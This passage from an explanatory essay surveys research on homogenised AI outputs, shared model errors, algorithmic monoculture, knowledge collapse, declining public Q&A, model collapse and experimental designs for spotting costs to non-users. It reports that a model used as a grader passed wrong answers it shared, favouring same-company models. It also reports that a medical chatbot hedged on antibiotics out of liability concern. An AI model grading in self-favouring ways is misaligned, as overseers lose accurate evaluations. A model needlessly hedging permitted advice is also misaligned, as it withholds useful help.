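Using assistants from different companies may not preserve much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' responses to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. It collected 50 responses to each request from every model and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

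Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers mean little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues selected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models' answers were therefore more alike than answers expressing different ideas, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

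The critique also corrects the original paper's main example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled responses from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. In their own test of 15 newer models, 81% of responses included a river. The two-group description was wrong, but responses dominated by a single metaphor still show little variety.

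However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be concentrated too. Neither paper measured this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that most submissions came from AI. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's study of other creative tasks, which did include people and found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

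### Models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are more serious than shared metaphors because they remove the benefit of a second opinion. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

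Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A second opinion from another leading company's model may therefore be less independent than it seems.

This agreement rate differs from the ρ in the charity example, where two advisers who are both wrong always agree because the question is yes-or-no. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so good models might choose the same ones for the same reasons well-informed people would. The study did not compare the models with people.

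Shared errors can distort evaluations too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

### When every firm adopts the better algorithm

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can make every firm worse off, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

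In one model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. A firm can rely on its own human evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently, or on a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to both firms. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm (the figures are invented). In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Suppose this factor is 0.50 for a human and 0.46 for the algorithm. A human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

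| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a human** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each gets 6.18, compared with 6.21 when they use separate human evaluators. The firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, so if the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss them. A separate evaluator would have given that candidate another chance. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% when they use separate human evaluators.

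Kleinberg and Raghavan study two firms that hire one after the other from the same pool of candidates, using either a shared algorithm or independent human evaluators. They prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used human evaluators. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is still better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

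The trap can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In this example, it exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with a human, while above it both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

The losses from sharing an algorithm can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, each of three firms gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552, and in another the total loss is about 4%. Under one standard ranking model, sharing does no harm.

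Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The theorem rules out only the worst outcomes, since losing half the value would still be a very large loss. Without the first assumption, the guarantee can fail. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if some workers cost more than they produce, sharing the algorithm can turn a total gain into a loss.

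### Rejected by everyone

A shared algorithm also concentrates mistakes on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants (the figures are invented). All ten would reject about one suitable applicant in ten million if their mistakes were independent, but one in five if they all used the same ranking. Each employer's error rate is the same either way, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines this pattern, known as *outcome homogenisation*.

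Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Up to 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all of them used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily unfair.

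When each firm had one job to fill, however, a shared model did not reduce the number of people hired. Those who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better on average, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from, but this average excludes everyone who was not hired. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made getting a job about twice as likely, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made similar errors, but their accuracy more than made up for this.

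### Scientists' careers and the range of science

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study outside the laboratory. The researchers used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, for research that used AI, and found about 311,000 (0.75%). Most of that period came before chatbots, so the results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

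Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. Already successful scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted papers into embeddings and took random batches of them. The *knowledge extent* of a batch is the distance from its average position to its most distant paper:

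KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and AI papers covered less ground in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Because the formula depends on one outlying paper, the researchers also measured how evenly papers were spread across topics. AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

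The abstract makes the stronger claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". That figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. The range of science shrinks only if AI research displaces work on other topics, which is plausible because researchers' time and funding are limited.

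Hao and colleagues find that the supply of data helps explain the concentration. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so the rewards draw scientists towards those topics and away from questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

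### When convergence is harmless

People should converge when they learn the right answer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI improved individual play while players settled on similar opening moves. If those openings are better, the stronger play may justify the lost variety. In the charity example, a shared model that is right 90% of the time is also better than the five original advisers, although nobody is left to catch its remaining mistakes. This defence of convergence is weaker for stories and toys, which have no single right answer, and for research, where nobody knows yet which topic will matter.

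Different prompts can restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and many more responses became impossible to classify. Meincke and Terwiesch recommend varying the prompts, starting from people's own ideas, and using several models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A company that needs fifty ideas has much more reason to follow this advice than someone who needs one birthday present, because the benefit of an unusual choice of present goes mostly to other people.

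The loss of variety also depends on the model and the setting. In the brainstorming research, GPT-4 produced more varied ideas than GPT-3.5 but still far fewer than people did, as Axios' *Study* (2025) reports. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combines results from many experiments, finds that AI makes work more uniform only in some settings. Showing people many AI-written ideas has increased the variety of their own.

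Laboratory tasks may overstate the loss of variety because everyone gives the same assignment to the same model, usually in one short session. Outside the laboratory, people have different projects and circumstances, so they ask for different things. But an experiment with a few hundred people can't measure what happens when hundreds of millions use the same few models for years. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, which makes their results hard to extend to either case.

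## Answers on demand and the decline of shared knowledge

People who solve problems often leave a record that helps others. Suppose a software library update breaks a programmer's code and she posts a question on a public forum. Another programmer answers it, and a year later someone corrects the answer. If 500 people with the same problem each save ten minutes by reading the exchange, they save about 83 hours in total (the figures are invented). An AI assistant might have given her a working fix in a minute and received a thumbs-up, but the exchange would have stayed private. Denton and colleagues note that general knowledge often builds up as a by-product of learning, so people who learn less may contribute less to it.

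The private answer does no harm if the assistant can give the same fix to the next 500 people. But it leaves later users, or later AI models, worse off if they would have needed a public exchange to find the answer.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this loss could build up over generations. People in the model make decisions using *general knowledge*, which is useful to everyone (such as how a disease works), and *context-specific knowledge*, which concerns one case (such as a particular patient's symptoms). In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both right.

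A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. Because each doctor's addition is tiny, doctors in the model choose how hard to work only for the sake of their own cases, and the benefit to everyone else is an externality. The AI gives advice about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case, and P the chance that knowledge of a given precision is accurate enough. With effort e, each person gets

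net benefit = P(X) · P(Y) − e^α/α, where Y = Y₀ + a·e + τ.

Y₀ is what the person knows without trying, a is how much effort teaches them about the case, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The number α, which is above 1, sets how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. The next generation inherits general knowledge of

X_next = 1 / (D + 1/(X + b·e)).

Here b is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, multiplied by the number of people who share it. D is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

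Effort is more worthwhile when there is more general knowledge, because the details of a case are more useful to someone who understands the field. Better AI advice reduces the value of that effort by giving people most of what it would reveal. People therefore try less, general knowledge shrinks, and the next generation has even less reason to try.

The table applies these equations to invented values (a = 4, b = 1,000, α = 1.2, Y₀ = 1 and D = 0.25). The first column is the chance that someone who makes no effort gets the context-specific part right.

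| Context-specific part right without effort | Long-run effort, compared with no AI | Decisions that succeed at first | Decisions that succeed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| 78% | 36% | 76% | 76% |
| 84% | 7% | 80% | 77% |
| 87% | 2% | 82% | 73% |
| 89% | 0.2% | 84% | 55% |
| 92% | 0% | 87% | 0% |

The most accurate version of the AI would do best in a trial run when it is first introduced, but it is the only version in the table that eventually leaves people unable to make any successful decisions. They fail because they have lost the general knowledge they need to use the AI's advice, which never gets worse in this example.

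### When knowledge collapses

Complete collapse is inevitable if the AI is accurate enough and effort responds strongly to its rewards. The elasticity ε = 1/(α − 1) measures the strength of that response and must be above 4. In the table it is 5.

The threshold for ε is 4 because of how effort scales when little general knowledge remains. The effort needed to maintain that knowledge is then proportional to X². The chance of getting the general part right is proportional to √X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as X shrinks, and the remaining knowledge is eventually lost.

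When the elasticity is high and the AI is less accurate, the outcome depends on how much knowledge a society starts with. If it starts above a critical stock, it settles at a high level of knowledge. Otherwise, its knowledge collapses. A more accurate AI raises the critical stock. Sharing knowledge among more people lowers it, but in very large communities the AI accuracy that society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share.

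With ε below 4, general knowledge declines as the AI becomes more accurate, but it never reaches zero at any finite accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare has a single peak whether or not effort is elastic, and greater accuracy beyond that peak makes people worse off. Successive improvements in advice add less and less benefit, while losing general knowledge does more harm as it becomes scarcer. In the table, long-run net benefit is highest near the third row. The peak can also be at zero accuracy, in which case any improvement in the AI reduces long-run welfare.

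### Testing the assumptions

With an elasticity above 4, people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for a unit of effort fell by 10%, and by more than 90% if it halved. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that the original paper does not estimate this elasticity. They expect it to vary between fields. Licensing, liability and professional pride keep doctors and engineers learning, while people who learn only to finish a task may stop as soon as a tool does it for them.

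The model also assumes that advice about a case is worthless without general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who must judge whether a recommendation makes sense, but much less so for a driver who follows a satnav without knowing the roads. Where people can act successfully on advice they don't understand, losing general knowledge would not reduce success to zero.

The model also simplifies by treating everyone in a generation as identical and making one choice about effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change its results on stability. A small group who kept learning no matter what the AI offered would prevent complete collapse by adding some general knowledge in every generation, but the stock could still settle at a low level.

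Acemoglu and colleagues also relax the assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge. In one extension, AI generates some itself, for example by finding proofs that a computer can check. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice about individual cases still reduces it. In a second extension, better AI also pools people's knowledge more widely. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy grows without limit, unless the pooling improves fast enough. With the table's value of α, their proof of this covers cases where each additional unit of τ eventually multiplies the pool by less than about 12.

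The model's original equations fix the AI's accuracy, so evidence that AI advice stays good would not refute the model. Kallel and El Louadi treat a decline in the quality of advice as its most distinctive prediction, but that prediction comes from their own simplified version. A better test is whether people still contribute to general knowledge and whether they can still use the advice.

### Peterson's earlier model

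Peterson had already used the term "knowledge collapse" for a different process, in which the range of information available to people gradually narrows (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the feedback loop in which language models tend to produce text near the centre of their training data, and people who rely on them mostly encounter that centre. These people's writing then moves towards it and becomes training data for later models.

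For example, a journalist writing about the best film of all time might ask ChatGPT for a list and then write the article themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses this case to show why software that detects AI-written text would not solve the problem, since the model chose the films but the journalist wrote the text. It adds that journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

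The two models therefore predict different things. Peterson's process could continue while people publish more than ever, so the relevant evidence is the homogenisation described in the previous section. Acemoglu and colleagues' process requires people to put less effort into learning, which should reduce contributions to public knowledge.

### Fewer questions and answers in public

Most of the evidence on contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Posts were already declining before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect of AI.

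del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to have less influence. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered university and research mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the first six months, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

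These figures combine questions and answers. Kallel and El Louadi describe the 25% as a decline in questions, but questions alone fell by about 10% on average, and that estimate was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because some users of the comparison sites also had access to ChatGPT. That seems reasonable if nothing else affected Stack Overflow differently from the comparison sites.

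Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, predicted Stack Overflow's traffic from a weighted combination of other large websites and found about a million fewer visits a day than predicted, a fall of 12%. Questions on its 50 most popular topics also declined compared with the same months a year earlier. Reddit's communities for programmers showed no detectable decline. Burtch and colleagues attribute this to stronger social ties on Reddit, although the sites differ in other ways too.

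The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer users withdrew. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by only about 8% among first-time users, about 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among people with more than 100. The comparisons may explain part of the difference. If newcomers also became scarcer on the other sites, only Burtch and colleagues' method would record the full decline.

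Stack Overflow has shrunk much further since then. By November 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the trend from before ChatGPT, according to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This comparison doesn't use another website as a control, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over those three years.

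*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a forum for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the share of accepted answers that came from the forum's highest-ranked users had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. Chat assistants can't explain that loss of experts, because it happened before they arrived.

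Page views and editing declined more for Wikipedia articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers, according to research cited in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that ChatGPT replaced some use of the encyclopedia, but comparing articles doesn't show how much Wikipedia lost overall. Lower readership matters less than lost editing, though people who stop reading an article can no longer notice its mistakes.

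Some of this knowledge may now be private rather than lost. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning could continue in private chats and companies' internal documents, where the public would have no access to it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that conversations with a commercial assistant belong to its owner, which could give established AI companies an advantage over new ones that rely on public data.

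People could also use the time they save to contribute in other ways, but *Coding Alone?* found evidence against a full shift from question sites to GitHub, where programmers share code and comment on each other's work. The link between how much a person produced and how much they took part in public exchanges there had weakened. Interactions that connected different projects declined less than others, but they still declined. These findings do not prove that AI caused the change.

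### Trivial questions and valuable ones

Stack Overflow seems to have lost good questions as well as bad ones. The loss would matter little if the missing questions were repetitive, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of posts, as measured by users' votes. Their main data end in May 2023, and votes are a limited measure of quality.

Over a longer period, the mix of questions shifted toward advanced ones. Han and colleagues used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, and intermediate ones fell from 53% to 35%. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

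These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions may have fallen too. If the total for Python fell by 80% relative to its earlier trend, as the total for all 30 languages did, there would now be 20 questions for every 100 that the trend would have produced. Basic questions would have fallen from about 33 to 1, intermediate ones from 53 to 7, and advanced ones from 15 to 11. On this rough calculation, most of the missing questions are easier ones, but more than a quarter of the advanced questions are missing too.

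The classifications are also less certain than they look. Four trained people classified 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124. The researchers checked the AI model against those 124, which were presumably the clearest cases.

Difficulty is an imperfect guide to value. A hard question about one company's unusual software may help nobody else, while an easy question about a new tool may help thousands. The least harmful question to lose is an easy one that the public archive already answers. Han and colleagues found that the share of easy questions fell mainly in subjects with plenty of existing material, and that the fall was not statistically significant in subjects with little. This is fairly reassuring, although easy questions also gave beginners a way to start taking part.

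A question-and-answer site can keep receiving answers while its most reliable contributors write fewer of them. Kim, Vitale and colleagues found that in the year after ChatGPT's release, people who had mostly asked questions posted more answers, but their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's and a smaller share were accepted. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, though a larger share of those were accepted.

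### Models trained on the output of models

AI developers also have a reason to worry about shared knowledge, because they train new models on public text. As AI-written text spreads online, later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. When this happens repeatedly, the models can degrade, which is called *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024, and Kallel and El Louadi summarise the result as a progressive loss of the rarest parts of the original data.

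Rare material disappears first, as a simple example with invented figures shows. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug. A model learns from these documents and writes 1,000 new ones, mentioning the side effect at the same average rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions it. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't recover the fact. After ten such rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%, even though no model was biased against it.

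Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this depends on throwing away the old data. If developers keep the original documents and add the new ones, the errors stay limited. In the example, the document that mentions the side effect would remain in every training set.

The two results are compatible because one is about replacing data and the other is about accumulating it. Developers can keep their old collections, so the reply is a strong answer to the most alarming version of model collapse. But old data can't replace the questions and corrections that people no longer publish. An archive from 2022, for example, won't include what people learned about a drug after its approval in 2026.

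Research in 2026 also found that collapse can happen without training. Many assistants search for documents and use them to write an answer. In simulations, *RAG Collapse* found that a model's responses collapse when the documents it retrieves are its own earlier writing. Preserving the training set would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the retrieved documents.

The effect of training on AI-written data also depends on whether the data can be checked. A program that plays a game or searches for a mathematical proof gets a reliable signal of success, so it can produce new and correct training material. Acemoglu and colleagues note that open-ended text usually has no such check. For this kind of text, they describe AI-written data as a supplement to human data, often made by rephrasing documents, and warn that training entirely on it can make models worse.

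### AI that adds to public knowledge

AI has already made large contributions to public knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes are available to biologists everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues mention systems that prove theorems with software that checks each step, and faster methods of matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. In such fields, AI can produce general knowledge and verify at least some of it.

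Assistants can also help people publish what they learn. Kim, Vitale and colleagues list drafting, explaining and translating among the tasks where AI lowers the effort of contributing. A nurse who has solved an equipment problem could turn her notes into clear instructions and publish them in three languages. Kallel and El Louadi argue that such help could increase shared knowledge even if people spend less time learning, because each hour of effort would add more to it.

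The increase might have to be large. In the third row of the table, where the AI gets the context-specific part right 84% of the time, people would put in about a twelfth of their original effort even if general knowledge were still at its original level. To keep it at that level, each hour of effort would have to add about 12 times as much to general knowledge as before. With a lower elasticity, the increase would be much smaller.

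Easier publishing doesn't guarantee useful contributions. Kim, Vitale and colleagues describe an interview study in which experienced Wikipedia editors used AI to write about new topics, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's rules. Volunteers can also spend longer checking a flawed AI-written article than its author spent producing it.

AI can help people learn by combining what many of them know, but not every way of doing so helps. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model a system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds its conclusions back to them. A suitable choice of training data can improve learning across many settings if the system updates slowly enough, but no choice does so reliably if it updates too quickly. In their model, specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data always improve learning,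 and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

Users' habits also matter. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI system. The simulations build on Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copied information goes out of date when too few people learn for themselves. The paradox remained when the AI was added, but disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn the answer themselves.

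## How to detect exported costs

To find a cost that a local metric leaves out, researchers have to follow people for longer than the metric covers, or compare whole groups of people who use AI to different extents. A/B tests, the experiments developers rely on most, usually do neither.

### Why A/B tests miss them

An A/B test that ends after two weeks can't detect the loss of a skill that fades over a year. A longer test could, but comparing users with non-users works only if the users don't affect the non-users. If users harm non-users, the non-users' scores fall, and the product looks better by comparison.

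Suppose the residents of a town score 50 on an index of how well they are doing when none of them uses a certain assistant (the figures are invented). The table shows what happens as more of them use it.

| Share of residents who use the assistant | Users' score | Non-users' score | Gap | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| 20% | 55 | 48 | 7 | 49.4 |
| 80% | 50 | 43 | 7 | 48.6 |

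An A/B test would find a gain of 7 points at either level of use, even as the town as a whole declines. At 20% use, users are 5 points better off than they would be without the assistant, and the other 2 points come from harm to non-users. At 80% use, users are no better off than they would be without it, so all 7 points come from harm to non-users. Each remaining non-user can still gain about 7 points by signing up, so the assistant would keep attracting customers.

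The same flaw can hide benefits. If users pass on what they learn, non-users improve too and the gap between the two groups shrinks. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes an online platform that tested a sharing feature in two ways at once, by assigning it to random individuals and to whole clusters of users. The individual test showed almost no effect on whether people were still using the platform a week later, while the cluster test showed a clear gain.

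Researchers often limit this contamination by giving the product to very few people. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which tested seven AI features at an online retailer, argues that effects on other customers were probably small because the features reached only a small fraction of them and most of the tests were short. That is a good reason to trust the estimates for a small, brief trial, but a trial at 20% use would not have revealed the results in the bottom row of the table.

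### Varying the share of users

A better experiment would compare communities, like the towns in the table, using a *randomised saturation design*. Researchers randomly choose what share of each community will get the product, then which people in each community get it. They measure everyone's outcomes, including those of people without access. The difference between people with and without access in the same community is the usual A/B result. The harm to outsiders is the difference between non-users in communities with many users and non-users in communities with few, which in the table is 43 − 48, or −5.

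The number of communities matters more than the number of people. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests for experiments with few communities. Suppose 60% of residents use an AI system in two towns and 20% do in two others. If the share of users didn't affect non-users, swapping the 60% and 20% labels between towns would not change the non-users' outcomes. There are only six ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six, however many residents the researchers surveyed. With five towns at each level, there are 252 ways, and the most extreme result would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time.

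Liu and colleagues also distinguish between an average effect of zero on non-users and no effect on any of them, which researchers might confuse. The average can be zero when some people gain and others lose. A test of whether *anyone* was affected avoids this problem, but a positive result doesn't show how many people were affected or by how much on average.

The standard analysis requires that communities do not affect each other, and that the number of users in a community matters but not who they are. Both conditions are doubtful for some of the costs in earlier sections. Freelancers compete for jobs with people in other countries, and programmers everywhere read the same public answers. If researchers varied AI use between towns, most of the harm would spread equally to every town, so comparing towns would not reveal it. The design is better suited to costs that stay within a school,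 a hospital or a firm.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used a design of this kind in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They first divided the doctors at random into two groups. They then offered a chatbot before the appointment to a random half of each doctor's patients in one group, and to no patients in the other. If doctors changed their habits after meeting patients who had consulted the chatbot, their other patients would be affected too.

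Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a baseline of 23%. These changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a developer could be sued if its chatbot recommends the wrong drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

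But the experiment found no effect on patients without access to the chatbot, whose treatment was similar whether or not their doctor also saw patients with access. The differences between the two groups of doctors also disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. This is evidence against one kind of exported cost, at a low level of use. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, so roughly one in twelve of their doctors' patients had consulted it. Doctors might still change their habits if most of their patients used it.

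The experiment also shows why an effect is not necessarily a cost. Fewer prescriptions may mean less overtreatment, or they may mean that some patients missed drugs they needed. Total spending did not change, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to know whether patients were better off overall.

### Following people for longer

A *long-term holdout* is the simplest way to look for costs that appear later. The developer keeps a small random group on the old version, or without a new feature, for perhaps a year after everyone else gets the update. It then compares the two groups on outcomes such as unaided skill, well-being or the state of their friendships. A holdout can reveal internalities, such as the gradual loss of skill described in the fourth section.

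Holdouts become less reliable over time. People in the holdout group may start using a rival's assistant, which makes the two groups more alike. People also drop out, and those who do may be the ones who were harmed. If a product harms 20 of every 100 users and half of those 20 stop answering surveys, the harmed share appears to be 11% instead of 20%. A holdout also does not detect harm to non-users. In the town with 80% use, the holdout group would score 43, and the product would appear to produce a 7-point gain every year.

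Waiting years for an answer is often impractical, since by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a faster method, the *surrogate index*, which predicts late outcomes from early ones. It uses two sets of data. One is historical and records both early outcomes, S, and a late outcome, Y. The other is a new experiment that has only had time to measure S. Researchers use the historical data to calculate

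index(S) = average Y among earlier people with early outcomes S,

and then estimate the long-term effect as the average index in the treated group minus the average index in the comparison group. In the economists' main example, a Californian job-training programme, employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The method works only if the product affects the late outcome solely through the early outcomes that researchers measured, and if early and late outcomes are related in the same way as in the historical data. An AI tutor can easily break both conditions. Suppose that before AI, students who scored 10 marks higher in practice went on to score 6 marks higher in the exam (the figures are invented). An assistant that supplies answers raises practice scores by 10 marks, so the index predicts a gain of 6 in the exam.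 But the practice marks no longer reflect the students' own work, and the students do worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues' experiment with high-school students had this pattern.

The score on a short test taken without AI would be a safer early measure, because copying an AI's answers can't raise it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) collects experiments that used such tests, and not all of them found harm. In one exam taken without AI, students who had practised with unrestricted AI tutoring scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Restricted access produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Bastani and colleagues found the reverse, so a developer can't assume that an assistant that gives full answers will reduce learning.

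### Outages and bans

Sometimes an accident or a government cuts off many people's access to an AI system at once. For example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023. Researchers can compare people who lost access with similar people elsewhere, before, during and after the interruption. Unlike an A/B test, a ban also cuts off a person's colleagues and competitors, so it can reveal effects that depend on many people using the product.

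A short interruption doesn't recreate a world in which people never had the product. Suppose a programmer produced 50 units of work a day before AI, produces 55 with it, and has lost enough skill to produce only 45 without it. An outage would suggest that the assistant adds 10 units a day, although she gained only 5 by adopting it. The other 5 are work she used to be able to do without it. Researchers can distinguish the gain from the lost skill only if they also know how much she produced before she adopted the assistant. Many people also get around bans, and an outage of a few hours is too short for public forums or friendships to recover.

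Removing a product from everyone can lead to different conclusions from removing it from one person. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared how much people valued other social apps when they alone lost TikTok and when everyone did. The value of the alternatives rose more under a collective ban, presumably because people's friends would move to them too. A study that asked individuals to give up an AI assistant might similarly underestimate how quickly public forums would revive if everyone gave it up.

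### The price of quitting alone and together

A *collective trap* is a product that people choose to use because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Researchers can detect one by asking people what payment they would accept to quit alone and comparing it with the payment they would accept for everyone to quit. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) did this for social media.

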